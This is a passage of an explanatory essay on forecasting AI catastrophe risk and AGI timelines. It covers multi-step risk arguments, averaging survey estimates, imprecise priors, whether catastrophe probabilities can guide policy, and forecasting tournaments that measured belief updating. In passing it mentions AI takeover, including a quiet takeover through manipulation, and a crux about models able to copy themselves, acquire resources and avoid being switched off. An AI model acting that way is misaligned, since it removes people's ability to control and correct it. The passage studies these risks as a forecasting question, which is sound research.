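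Carlsmith replied that some arguments do depend on many things being true. His example is a prediction that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats them, where multiplying the probabilities is appropriate. He thinks a good argument should have as many steps as its subject requires, and that a cause shared by several steps should be a separate step. In his view, the case for AI catastrophe has at least two or three separate parts, and the difficulty of alignment has little to do with when AI arrives or how well governments respond.

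They each tried both a short and a long version of the argument.

| | Three steps | Six steps |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 65% × 35% × 20% = 4.6% | 5.1% |
| Soares | 85% × 95% × 95% = 77% | 69% |

Soares's estimate falls by eight points when he uses more steps, which supports his claim that even people who know about the problem don't fully correct for it. Carlsmith's rises slightly, though it should have fallen or stayed the same, because every scenario in his six-step version also fits his three-step one. The difference is small, and he says he was already used to thinking in six steps, so the comparison is a weak test of whether the number of steps affected his estimate.

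With three steps each, Soares's estimate is still 17 times Carlsmith's, so the number of steps can't explain most of their disagreement. Soares's estimate is higher mainly because he considers alignment much harder and takeover much more likely.

Soares also objects to multiplying probabilities only for the steps that lead to catastrophe. One could instead list what survival requires, such as 20 years to prepare, an easy technical problem and a careful research culture. Giving these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% would put the chance of survival at 22.5%. Carlsmith answers that this works only if survival needs all three, and that people might survive without one of them. Catastrophe might likewise happen without one of his own six steps, which he recognises when he calls his estimate a lower bound. But he doubts that catastrophes outside those steps make up half of the total risk.

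### Distributions instead of single numbers

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), Alex Bates, who writes online as Froolow, replaced the single probabilities with ranges of opinion. He wrote it for a competition held by the Future Fund, a charitable fund that put the chance of catastrophe at 15% if AGI is built. He surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. He asked them about disasters in which people lose control of AGI, on the assumption that it will be invented.

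Multiplying the average answers gave 18.7%. Bates then had a computer pick one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiply the six answers and repeat this 5,000 times. Slightly more than half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. His headline figure, an average of all the results, was 1.6%.

The results bunch at the low end because high answers to other questions can't make up for one low answer. If someone answers 60% to four of the six questions, 10% to the fifth and 100% to the sixth, the product is only 1.3%.

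Bates used the geometric mean of the odds for his headline estimate. This means converting each probability to odds, multiplying the odds together, taking the nth root for n estimates, and converting the result back to a probability. Critics argued that he should have used the arithmetic mean, which gives about 9.7%.

A small example shows why this matters. A machine is equally likely to be one of two types, one that fails 1% of the time and one that fails 49% of the time. The arithmetic mean is 25%. The geometric mean of the odds is

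$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{99} \times \frac{49}{51}} \approx 0.099$$

which is a probability of 9%. Now suppose that a bet pays $80 if the machine fails and loses $20 if it doesn't. Someone who believes 9% would refuse, expecting to lose about $11. But out of 200 such machines, 100 of each type, about 50 will fail. Betting on all of them wins $4,000 and loses $3,000. The arithmetic mean is the right guide to bets like this, and so to any decision that depends on how likely a catastrophe is.

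The geometric mean is easier to justify when the numbers are several people's guesses about one quantity. Some forecasting research supports using it there, although this is disputed. Bates started with guesses of that kind, but his simulation turned them into possible levels of risk, and his critics think he should have switched to the arithmetic mean at that point. The order of the calculation also changes the answer a lot.

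| Calculation from the same survey | Risk |
|---|---|
| Combine each step's answers with the geometric mean of odds, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Combine each step's answers with the arithmetic mean, then multiply | 9.7% |
| Multiply random combinations, then take the arithmetic mean | 9.7% |
| Multiply random combinations, then take the geometric mean of odds | 1.6% |

The arithmetic mean gives the same result whether the averaging comes before or after the multiplication, because the simulation draws each step independently. With the geometric mean of odds, averaging first gives a result twelve times higher. This method gives very confident answers extra influence, so it raises the average for a typical step, where most answers were high, and lowers the average of the products, most of which are low.

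Bates borrowed his approach from Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, who used it in 2018 to explain why we see no alien civilisations. They estimated the probability that there are none to see, and wider uncertainty raises that probability. The chance of an AI catastrophe, however, is an average over the possible levels of risk, and wider uncertainty doesn't by itself lower an average.

A later team confirmed this with an interactive version of Carlsmith's argument, built in the modelling software Analytica. As they widened the uncertainty around his six probabilities, the median result fell from 5% to about 0.75%, while the mean hardly changed. They also noted that the effect reverses if the model instead lists things that must go right for humanity to survive. More uncertainty then makes catastrophe look more likely, so the shift in the median is not evidence about AI.

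Bates accepts that people could dispute whether 1.6% represents fair betting odds. He cares more about the spread, and concludes that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%. If so, he argues, finding out whether we are in a low-risk or a high-risk world would be very valuable, since each calls for a different strategy.

The survey doesn't quite support that conclusion. A respondent who answers 50% may think the outcome is a coin toss, or may think we are equally likely to be in a world where the risk is 1% or one where it is 99%. Only the second respondent thinks there is a hidden fact to discover, but both give the same answer. The spread of answers therefore shows how much people disagree, which may be very different from how much the risk varies between possible worlds.

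Another problem is that drawing each step from a different person can lower the average estimate. Suppose there are only two respondents, a pessimist who gives every step 90% and an optimist who gives every step 10%. The pessimist's overall risk is 53% and the optimist's is almost zero, so their average is 27%. Random mixing gives an average of 1.6%, because almost every combination includes some of the optimist's answers. Real respondents are less extreme, but those who gave one very low answer tended to give others. Bates says his method is "incredibly brittle" when answers are related in this way. When he asked people directly for the overall risk, the average was 23%.

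### Changing the structure

A companion essay by Bates, written for a later competition, kept the probabilities the same but changed the model's structure. Carlsmith's steps don't have dates, so nothing can interrupt them. Bates turned them into a race between an AI catastrophe, a solution to alignment and unrelated disasters such as nuclear war, in which whichever comes first prevents the others. This lowered the estimated risk of an out-of-control AI catastrophe from 9.8% to 6.7%.

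The median respondent expected a catastrophe, if there was one, between 2054 and 2057, and a solution to alignment in 2060. In a model that uses only those medians, the catastrophe always comes first. But if the model includes uncertainty by treating the dates as independent, with means of 2055 and 2060 and standard deviations of ten years, alignment is solved first 36% of the time.

The new structure optimistically treats alignment as a problem that researchers solve at a single moment, after which the risk is zero. Some of the risk it removes also reappears as other disasters. Modeling more than one AGI would raise the estimate, because controlling one doesn't mean controlling the next. Both of Bates's models consider only one. If three systems each had an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 14%.

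People who discussed the Analytica model at a workshop found other structural problems. They thought it was odd to require a trillion dollars of damage, because an AI that took over quietly through manipulation and economic pressure might cause little visible harm until it had control. They also thought Carlsmith's structure was biased towards optimism, but that a model in which survival needs everything to go right would be biased towards pessimism.

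The Analytica model also lets users combine the six steps with broader considerations, such as the poor record of past predictions of doom and what happened to other species when humans arrived. The workshop's participants wanted these outside priors to count as much as the detailed model, more than its builders had allowed. If the six steps give 10% and the outside view gives 1%, equal weights produce 5.5%, and giving the detailed model three times the weight produces 7.8%. The outside figure depends on the choice of reference class.

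### Where the number comes from

| What changes | Estimates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Data: capability and incentives become certain | 5.1% to 9.9% | 1.9 |
| Judged inputs: Carlsmith's low and high values | 1% to 40% | 40 |
| Judged inputs: Carlsmith's and Soares's three steps | 4.6% to 77% | 17 |
| Summary: four ways to combine one survey | 1.6% to 18.7% | 12 |
| Structure: adding dates to the steps | 9.8% to 6.7% | 1.5 |

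Inputs set by judgment have by far the largest effect. The first row overstates the effect of the data by assuming that five years of progress have completely settled two of the six steps, and even then the estimate doesn't quite double. The summary method also has a large effect, but this is easier to deal with because the arithmetic mean is the right choice for anyone who wants the probability of a catastrophe.

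The small ratio for structure offers limited reassurance because it comes from one change to one model. Bates searched for published models of AI risk that gave a probability for each step and found eleven. These were Carlsmith's model and ten reviews of it that kept his structure but changed the numbers.

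## Using a range of priors in place of one

A forecaster who can't justify choosing one prior can report the answer for every prior that seems reasonable. Statisticians call this robust Bayesian analysis. The forecaster applies Bayes' rule to each prior in a set, then takes the lowest and highest of the resulting probabilities, a procedure Walley (2002) describes in *Reconciling frequentist properties with the likelihood principle*.

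For example, if AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, the full range of first-trial probabilities that Davidson considers defensible gives a 0.32% to 7.8% chance that it will arrive by the end of 2036. His preferred value gives 2.6%. Reporting the full range, rather than only the 2.6%, shows readers how much the forecast depends on the prior.

A single number can also be more precise than anyone's evidence justifies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* asks how confident we should be that the world will have warmed by more than four degrees by 2080. Someone who answers 0.75 would struggle to explain why they didn't answer 0.7497.

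### Walley's imprecise beta model

Davidson chose the ends of his range by judgement. The statistician Peter Walley proposed a set of priors that together express no opinion about the chance of success. Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, explains a general version of it. Each prior is equivalent to *s* virtual trials, of which a share *t* succeeded. The forecaster fixes *s*, which sets how firm the priors are, and lets *t* take every value between 0 and 1. After *h* successes in *n* real trials, the chance that the next one succeeds is

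$$\frac{h + st}{n + s}, \quad \text{which lies between} \quad \frac{h}{n+s} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{h+s}{n+s}$$

Before any trials, the range is 0 to 100%. After *n* failures and no successes, it is 0 to *s*/(*n* + *s*). After 70 years without AGI, the upper bound for the next year is 1/71 (1.4%) if *s* is 1 and 2/72 (2.8%) if *s* is 2.

| Years of failure | Next year, *s* = 1 | Next year, *s* = 2 | Next ten years, *s* = 1 | Next ten years, *s* = 2 |
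|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0–100% | 0–100% | 0–100% | 0–100% |
| 10 | 0–9.1% | 0–17% | 0–50% | 0–74% |
| 70 | 0–1.4% | 0–2.8% | 0–12.5% | 0–23% |
| 700 | 0–0.14% | 0–0.28% | 0–1.4% | 0–2.8% |

The set with *s* = 2 includes the uniform prior behind Laplace's rule, and the set with *s* = 1 includes the Jeffreys prior, so a forecaster who reports the range doesn't have to choose how to split the virtual trials between successes and failures. Davidson's preferred prior is much firmer, equivalent to one success in 300 trials. A set with *s* = 300 would include it, but would also include priors with nearly 300 virtual successes, so the upper bound for next year would be 81%.

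Unlike most ignorance priors, Walley's bounds don't depend on how someone lists the possibilities. As Bradley (2022) explains in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, they stay the same if categories are merged or renamed. The length of a trial hardly matters either. With *s* = 2, counting months instead of years moves the upper bound for the next ten years from 23.3% to 23.4%.

The width of the range shows how much evidence there is. Someone with a uniform prior gives an unfamiliar coin a 50% chance of heads both before any flips and after 100 heads and 100 tails. Using a range of priors with *s* = 2, the chance of heads narrows from 0–100% to 49.5–50.5% over the same flips. A decision-maker who sees the range can therefore tell whether more flips might be worthwhile.

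The range can also show whether a decision depends on the prior. Suppose that preparing for AGI next year costs 1 and would prevent a loss of 50 if it arrived. Preparing is worthwhile if the chance of arrival is above 2%. No prior in the set justifies preparing when *s* = 1, but only some do when *s* = 2, so the decision-maker then has to choose among them. A government can't avoid this choice the way a gambler can decline a bet, because failing to decide means not preparing.

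### What the range costs

The lower bound stays at zero until the first success. The upper bound, like the forecast from Laplace's rule, falls every year without AGI. The range reflects ignorance about the yearly chance of success, but it is calculated as if that chance were constant. Someone who extrapolates METR's time horizons could reasonably give a figure for next year far above 2.8%.

If *s* were unlimited, 70 years of failure would have no effect on the range, though including every prior in this way may seem more honest. Bernard says of this case, "You never learn anything!" The upper bound for next year is 50% if *s* is 70 and 90% if *s* is 630, and it approaches 100% as *s* grows.

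Philosophers call this belief inertia. Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* discusses an example from the philosopher James Joyce, in which a coin of unknown bias lands heads 500 times in 1,000 flips. Updating on these flips moves each prior's probability of heads towards 50%. But for any probability between 0 and 1, some prior in the set still assigns that probability to heads on the next flip.

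Joyce accepts this result, arguing that someone who knows nothing about the coin also doesn't know how the flips should change their opinion. Walley likewise considers the set of all priors an appropriate, though trivial, model of complete ignorance.

Vallinder replies that the problem would spread far beyond coins. Joyce uses a set of priors on the grounds that people shouldn't go beyond their evidence. If that means including every prior their evidence doesn't rule out, they will be as unsure as possible about everything the evidence doesn't logically settle, including whether a friend will have a very spicy curry tonight. Vallinder considers this a decisive reason to reject Joyce's view.

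### Ways to make the set learn

Joyce mentions, without endorsing it, the idea of removing priors that start close to 0 or 1. Vallinder proves that this isn't enough. A prior equivalent to 8,000 successes in 10,000 trials starts at 80%, which isn't close to 0 or 1, yet 70 failures lower it only to 79.4%. However many failures there are, a firm enough prior will stay near 80%.

Bradley therefore recommends limiting firmness, as Walley did by fixing *s*. The set then responds to evidence, but somebody has to pick the limit, and Bradley thinks it should depend on how much risk of error a person accepts when drawing conclusions. Someone who wants to be at least 80% confident of heads after ten heads in ten flips needs an *s* of 2.5 or less, because 10/12.5 is 80%, but they could as easily have chosen 70% or 90%.

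Another remedy is to discard any prior that gave the evidence too low a probability. With first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000, Davidson's formula puts the chance of 70 years without AGI at 11%, 59% and 93%. A threshold of 10% keeps all three priors, and the forecast for 2036 ranges from 0.9% to 11%. A threshold of 20% discards the first prior, and the range narrows to 0.9% to 5.6%. If the forecaster instead applies the 20% threshold each year, no prior is discarded, because each one always gave the coming year at least a 90% chance of passing without AGI. Vallinder adds that the order of the evidence can matter and that the rule can discard every prior.

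Forecasters can also attach a weight to each prior and update the weights, as Davidson does with his hyperprior, but they have to choose the starting weights. Moss (2020), in *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences*, looks for rules that apply to the set of priors as a whole. Vallinder finds both weights and letting people choose their own set promising, but he concedes that a free choice of set loses much of the advantage over a free choice of prior. A set still lets cautious people stay closer to their evidence than a single number would.

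Someone who keeps a very wide set of priors may have trouble acting on it. *Should you go with your best guess?* warns that if our estimates ought to be this imprecise, we might be clueless about how our decisions affect the long-term future.

### Are catastrophe probabilities fit for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should disregard such probabilities altogether. They say that a government that restricts people's freedom has to justify this to people who may reasonably disagree, and that none of the three ways of supporting a probability works for an AI catastrophe. They don't object to forecasting as research or as an aid to private decisions.

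Inductive estimates need a reference class. An insurer's estimate of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on which past drivers it uses, which is good enough for setting a price. For AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these bears on the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone can build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

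Deductive estimates need a reliable theory. Astronomers have one for asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts, can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, and can estimate how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. AI risk depends on technology and government, for which no comparable theory exists. Estimates based on the brain's computation rest on much weaker assumptions and don't address loss of control. Carlsmith's 5% estimate also lacks a reliable theory, since multiplying six judgements doesn't provide one for any of them.

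Narayanan and Kapoor call subjective estimates of AI risk "feelings dressed up as numbers". In a 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that these figures mostly reflect the priors people held when they joined the field, because there is so little evidence that could change those priors. They also suspect that the estimates are biased upward, since people who worry about AI are more likely to work on its risks.

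A good track record is only weak evidence that a forecaster estimates rare events well, because overestimating them barely worsens the forecaster's score. If one forecaster always reported the true probability and another did the same but never went below 1%, we would need around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would score better under a logarithmic score. We would need around a trillion with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between forecast and outcome.

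However, the same arithmetic also makes underestimates hard to detect. If a third forecaster reports zero whenever the true probability is below 1%, the expected Brier penalty is the same as for the one who rounds up. The logarithmic score gives a forecast of zero an infinite penalty, but only if the event happens. So the argument is a good reason to distrust track records on extinction, but not to think the true risk is lower than forecasters say.

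### The reply that uncertainty cuts both ways

A reader of the essay argued similarly that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in either of their claims, that restricting AI development is unnecessary and that it would probably increase the risk. They had partly anticipated this objection, arguing that the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict others' freedom, so possible overestimates of the risk deserve more scrutiny. This is a defensible principle about legitimate government, but it doesn't help estimate how large the danger is.

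If a best guess could be off by a large factor, averaging over the possible values can give a higher probability than the guess. Suppose someone's best guess is 1%, but they think it could be off by a factor of ten in either direction and consider 0.1% and 10% equally likely. The average is about 5%.

Forecast dates can also be too early or too late. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment by Jacob Steinhardt from 2021 to 2023, in which both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH, a mathematics test. The actual results fell in the far upper tail of their forecasts. People who doubt AGI forecasts therefore have no special reason to expect AGI later than predicted.

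Narayanan and Kapoor do offer governments a rule that needs no probability, which is to adopt policies that suit a range of risk estimates and are helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible. The second condition is stricter than it looks, because it requires every policy to be helpful at the bottom of the range, where Walley's lower bound also lies. A fire extinguisher would fail this test, since it isn't worth buying if the risk of fire is negligible. The reader proposed that policies should also be helpful if the risk is high. Few policies will be the best choice at both ends of the range, so a government still has to decide how much to give up at one end for protection at the other.

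Their objections apply less to forecasts of AGI dates than to forecasts of catastrophe. They accept forecasts of AI milestones, where forecasters can build up a track record. Researchers also now have data on trends in AI's abilities, but nobody has comparable data for loss of control.

### Belief and plausibility

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes asking experts for more than a probability. Lohn imagines a six-sided die of which we have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. Belief is the strength of the evidence for an outcome. We know of one star, so our belief that a star will come up is 1/6. Plausibility is what remains after subtracting the evidence against the outcome from 1. We know two sides are blank, so the plausibility of a star is 4/6. Ignorance is the difference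 between plausibility and belief, which here is 3/6.

Lohn wants experts to divide 100% among evidence for catastrophe, evidence against it and ignorance. Leaving ignorance aside, the probability is the first number divided by the sum of the first two. A probability of 25% could then describe very different opinions:

| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
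| Well-informed expert | 25% | 75% | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| Expert who knows very little | 0.1% | 0.3% | 99.6% | 0.1% | 99.7% |

A policymaker might ask the first expert for a plan and the second for more research. People who seem to disagree may also agree about part of the question. Lohn shows that a sceptic who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% and a worried expert who puts it at 25% could have the same belief in catastrophe, 0.05%. They would then disagree only about how strong the evidence against catastrophe is and how much they don't know.

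Converting these numbers into a probability again requires a prior. Lohn's formula puts the chance of a star at 1/3 because it assumes that the unseen sides resemble the seen ones. If we instead give each unseen side an even chance of having a star, the chance rises to 5/12. For the expert who knows very little, the same change raises the probability of catastrophe from 25% to 50%.

Combining experts' estimates requires more judgement. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, their combined belief is 32% and the plausibility is 100%. If the remainders are instead evidence against catastrophe, a standard method called Dempster's rule gives a belief and a plausibility of 4.2%. In that same case, Yager's rule, which treats conflict between experts as ignorance, gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%.

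Lohn admits that different rules can give strange and varied results, and that these measures are still attempts to quantify the unknowable. His practical advice, which doesn't depend on the rules, is that policymakers should keep asking for the probability but also ask how strong the evidence is for and against the outcome. He expects the answers may include alarmingly high plausibilities, which could lead to more aggressive policies. Narayanan and Kapoor draw nearly the opposite lesson from the same ignorance.

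### Scenarios and triggers

Sarma and colleagues, writing for the research organisation RAND, advise governments to use forecasts as military planners use scenarios. Planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They look for situations that are plausible, would matter a lot and lack adequate preparation. A government can use a list of scenarios, but not a median date, to see which of its plans would fail if AGI came early. But someone still has to judge which scenarios are plausible enough to include.

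The timing of a response should depend on the kind of policy. Sarma and colleagues would base security measures on the shorter plausible timelines, because being unprepared for a dangerous capability does much more harm than building the means to test for it too early. Help for displaced workers can wait until AI visibly affects jobs, though governments need years to set up the programmes that would deliver it. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that excessive precaution has downsides that are harder to see, such as rules that favour large companies and research that nobody pursues.

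They also recommend agreeing in advance on observations that would prompt a reassessment. Two of their examples are AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, and AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either would mean revising the assumptions behind longer timelines. The first may be close, because METR's time horizons will reach two working weeks around March 2027 if they keep growing at their recent pace. However, people may disagree about whether success on METR's tasks counts as completing such projects.

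Sarma and colleagues don't want these triggers to set off automatic responses. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered benchmarks designed to last for years, and no one of these events changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, and the right response depends on circumstances. But officials who haven't committed to a response can explain away a trigger after it happens, much as a forecaster with a firm prior can discount a surprising result.

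Sarma and colleagues would also change the questions that forecasters answer, asking them to estimate how AI timelines or risks would change under different policies. A 20% chance of some event doesn't help an official who wants to know whether a particular policy would make it less likely. Sarma and colleagues admit that if the shortest timelines are right, many of the preparations they recommend won't be ready in time, so they would start with the ones that governments can carry out quickly.

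## What happened when forecasters who disagreed shared their evidence

In 2022 and 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together forecasters with different priors to compare their reasons, and both times the two sides finished nearly as far apart as they had started. Some of the difference between any two forecasts comes from the wording of the question, which can move the answer by decades.

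### How wording changes the answer

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. According to Sarma and colleagues, this was still the latest large survey of its kind in early 2026. The median dates were 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues read the second question as also requiring the economy to adopt the machines, which may explain part of the 69-year gap.

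Different phrasings of a single definition shift the median by another 10 to 15 years. That is similar in size to the change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT was released and the first median moved 13 years earlier.

The summary figure also depends on whether one uses the median or the mean. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that 1,321 of the researchers estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because some respondents gave very high figures.

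### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants answered up to 172 questions and discussed them in four stages.

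Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that AI experts and superforecasters did not materially change each other's forecasts in four months. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%. For AI catastrophes in general, including those with survivors, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. Experts were more pessimistic than superforecasters about every extinction risk, but the difference was much larger for AI.

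By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual results on four tests of AI.

| Test | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
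| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The four results aren't independent, because anyone who expected fast progress in general would have done well on all of them. If they were independent, we could multiply the likelihood ratios in the last column, which would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to one. Since they aren't, the combined evidence may be little stronger than a single ratio of about three.

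On climate technology, the experts made the larger errors. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than members of the public, but the typical individual in either group was no more accurate than a simple rule that assumes no change or one that extends the current trend.

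Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-run risk, so sceptics can't say that the best forecasters in the tournament were the least worried. The superforecasters' errors on AI progress give only limited support to people who worry about AI, because those errors were mainly about speed, and most superforecasters already expected powerful AI by 2100.

### Eight weeks of argument

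Critics of the tournament suggested that the two sides had never properly engaged. One participant noticed that discussion faded over the months, and another saw nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. Alexander doubted that people could absorb the case for extinction risk in a couple of months of debate while also working on a dozen other questions.

The institute therefore ran a smaller project in April and May 2023. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Rosenberg and colleagues published the full results in 2024, and *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg and Karger, 2025) presented the study in the journal *Risk Analysis*. The participants were 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended or approved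 many of the concerned participants.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read background material on AI risk and questioned specialists from organisations including DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. They summarised each other's views and looked for the cruxes of their disagreement.

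The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined this as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, in which the population stays below one million or annual world output stays below $1 trillion.

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
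| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4, a reason unrelated to the sceptics' arguments. One of these three went from 60% to 30%. Another concerned participant moved some probability from extinction to an AI takeover that people survive, and another had found that early humans' record of wiping out related species was less bleak than expected.

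Five of the sceptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them, one corrected a typing error and one made no change. One sceptic raised a forecast from 0.4% to 1.1% because there might be a period when AIs are taking control but aren't yet clearly superior to humans. Another doubled a forecast after seeing that most other people's were higher.

At the end, moving the median sceptic to the concerned group's 20% would have taken evidence with a likelihood ratio of

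$$\frac{0.20/0.80}{0.0012/0.9988} \approx 208$$

The ratio at the start was 333. The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth in percentage points, but by only 8% in log odds, which measure the strength of evidence.

### The value of information

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of which would be settled by 2030. The organisers chose the most promising and, for each one, asked everyone to estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe, the chance that the crux event happens, and the chance of a catastrophe if it does. These estimates imply the chance of a catastrophe if the event doesn't happen.

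Rosenberg and colleagues then calculated the value of information, which measures how much someone expects to learn about the main question from the answer to a crux. It uses a standard measure of the distance between an old probability *q* and a new one *p*:

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = p \log_{10}\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log_{10}\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

This is how much better someone who now believes *p* expects to score, on a logarithmic scoring rule, by reporting *p* instead of *q*. If *U* is the catastrophe and *C* is the crux event, the value of information is the average distance over the two possible answers:

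$$\text{VOI} = P(C)\,D\big(P(U \mid C)\,\|\,P(U)\big) + P(\text{not } C)\,D\big(P(U \mid \text{not } C)\,\|\,P(U)\big)$$

One crux was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can devise effective ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside a controlled setting. A concerned participant with the alias Yael gave this a 31.5% chance. Her risk estimate was 22.9%, which would rise to 30.5% if it happened and fall to 19.4% if it didn't. The two distances are 0.0066 and 0.0016, so

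$$\text{VOI} = 0.315 \times 0.0066 + 0.685 \times 0.0016 \approx 0.0032$$

Knowing for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe would be worth 0.234 to Yael on the same scale, so the METR question gives her 1.35% of the most she could learn.

A crux has no value if its answer wouldn't change the risk estimate, however uncertain that answer is. In the data accompanying the study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, a sceptic called Eve gave a 15% chance to a set of serious AI-assisted cyberattacks, but her risk estimate was 3% whether or not they happened.

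The table shows the groups' median answers for five cruxes. Each figure is a separate median, so a row doesn't describe any one person's beliefs.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if yes / no | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk if yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds the three abilities | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
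| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% / 19% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| The US economy grows by at least 4% a year on average | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

Some popular topics, including American economic growth and whether the government requires testing of AI systems before release, had no value for the median person in either group. Even from their own best question, the median participant in the concerned group would learn only 5.3% of the maximum, and the median sceptic 9.5%.

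The concerned group expected to learn more from whether world economic growth exceeds 15% in a single year by 2070 than from any crux that resolves in 2030. Of the 22 participants, ten said such growth would make them more worried about extinction, and eight said it would make them less worried. Some of the eight thought it would show that people could control very powerful AI.

### Why people don't expect to change their minds

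Anyone whose probabilities are consistent expects their view to stay the same on average, because the current probability is already the average of the possible future ones:

$$P(U) = P(C)\,P(U \mid C) + P(\text{not } C)\,P(U \mid \text{not } C)$$

Yael's expected forecast is 0.315 × 30.5% + 0.685 × 19.4% = 22.9%, the same as her starting forecast. She expects her forecast to change, but the possible increases and decreases balance out when weighted by their probabilities. If she expected to become more worried on average, she should already be more worried.

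During the project, one sceptic said on a call that there was perhaps a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change his forecast, and that the change would almost certainly be upwards. He then realised that his forecast might be too low, and raised it tenfold.

The same rule limits how likely a sceptic can think they are to change their forecast sharply. Someone whose forecast is 0.12% can see at most a 0.6% chance that it will be 20% on any particular future date, since 0.6% of 20% is 0.12%. A sceptic who says that almost nothing that happens by 2030 is likely to change their mind may therefore be consistent.

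People can, however, expect their opponents' estimates to move towards their own. A sceptic called Blake put the risk at 0.20% and gave the METR finding a 15% chance, about half of Yael's figure. If Blake is right about that chance, Yael's estimate should fall on average from 22.9% to 21.1%. If Yael is right, Blake's should rise on average from 0.200% to 0.204%. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that the two sides could bet on differences like this.

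### The value of discrimination

A question can teach two people a lot without bringing them together. The value of discrimination measures how much closer their views should be once they know the answer. It starts from the distance between person A, who believes *a*, and person B, who believes *b*. Rosenberg and colleagues add the distance from A to B and the distance from B to A, which simplifies to

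$$\Delta = D(a \,\|\, b) + D(b \,\|\, a) = (a-b)\,\log_{10}\frac{a/(1-a)}{b/(1-b)}$$

So Δ is the gap in probability multiplied by the gap in log odds. The value of discrimination is today's distance minus the expected distance after the answer:

$$\text{VOD} = \Delta_{\text{now}} - \big[P(C)\,\Delta_{C} + P(\text{not } C)\,\Delta_{\text{not } C}\big]$$

A positive result means the pair should converge, and a negative one means they should move further apart. Since the two people disagree about *P(C)*, the formula uses the geometric mean of their odds, which gives a probability of 22.2% for Blake and Yael.

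| | Blake's risk estimate | Yael's risk estimate | Distance Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 0.493 |
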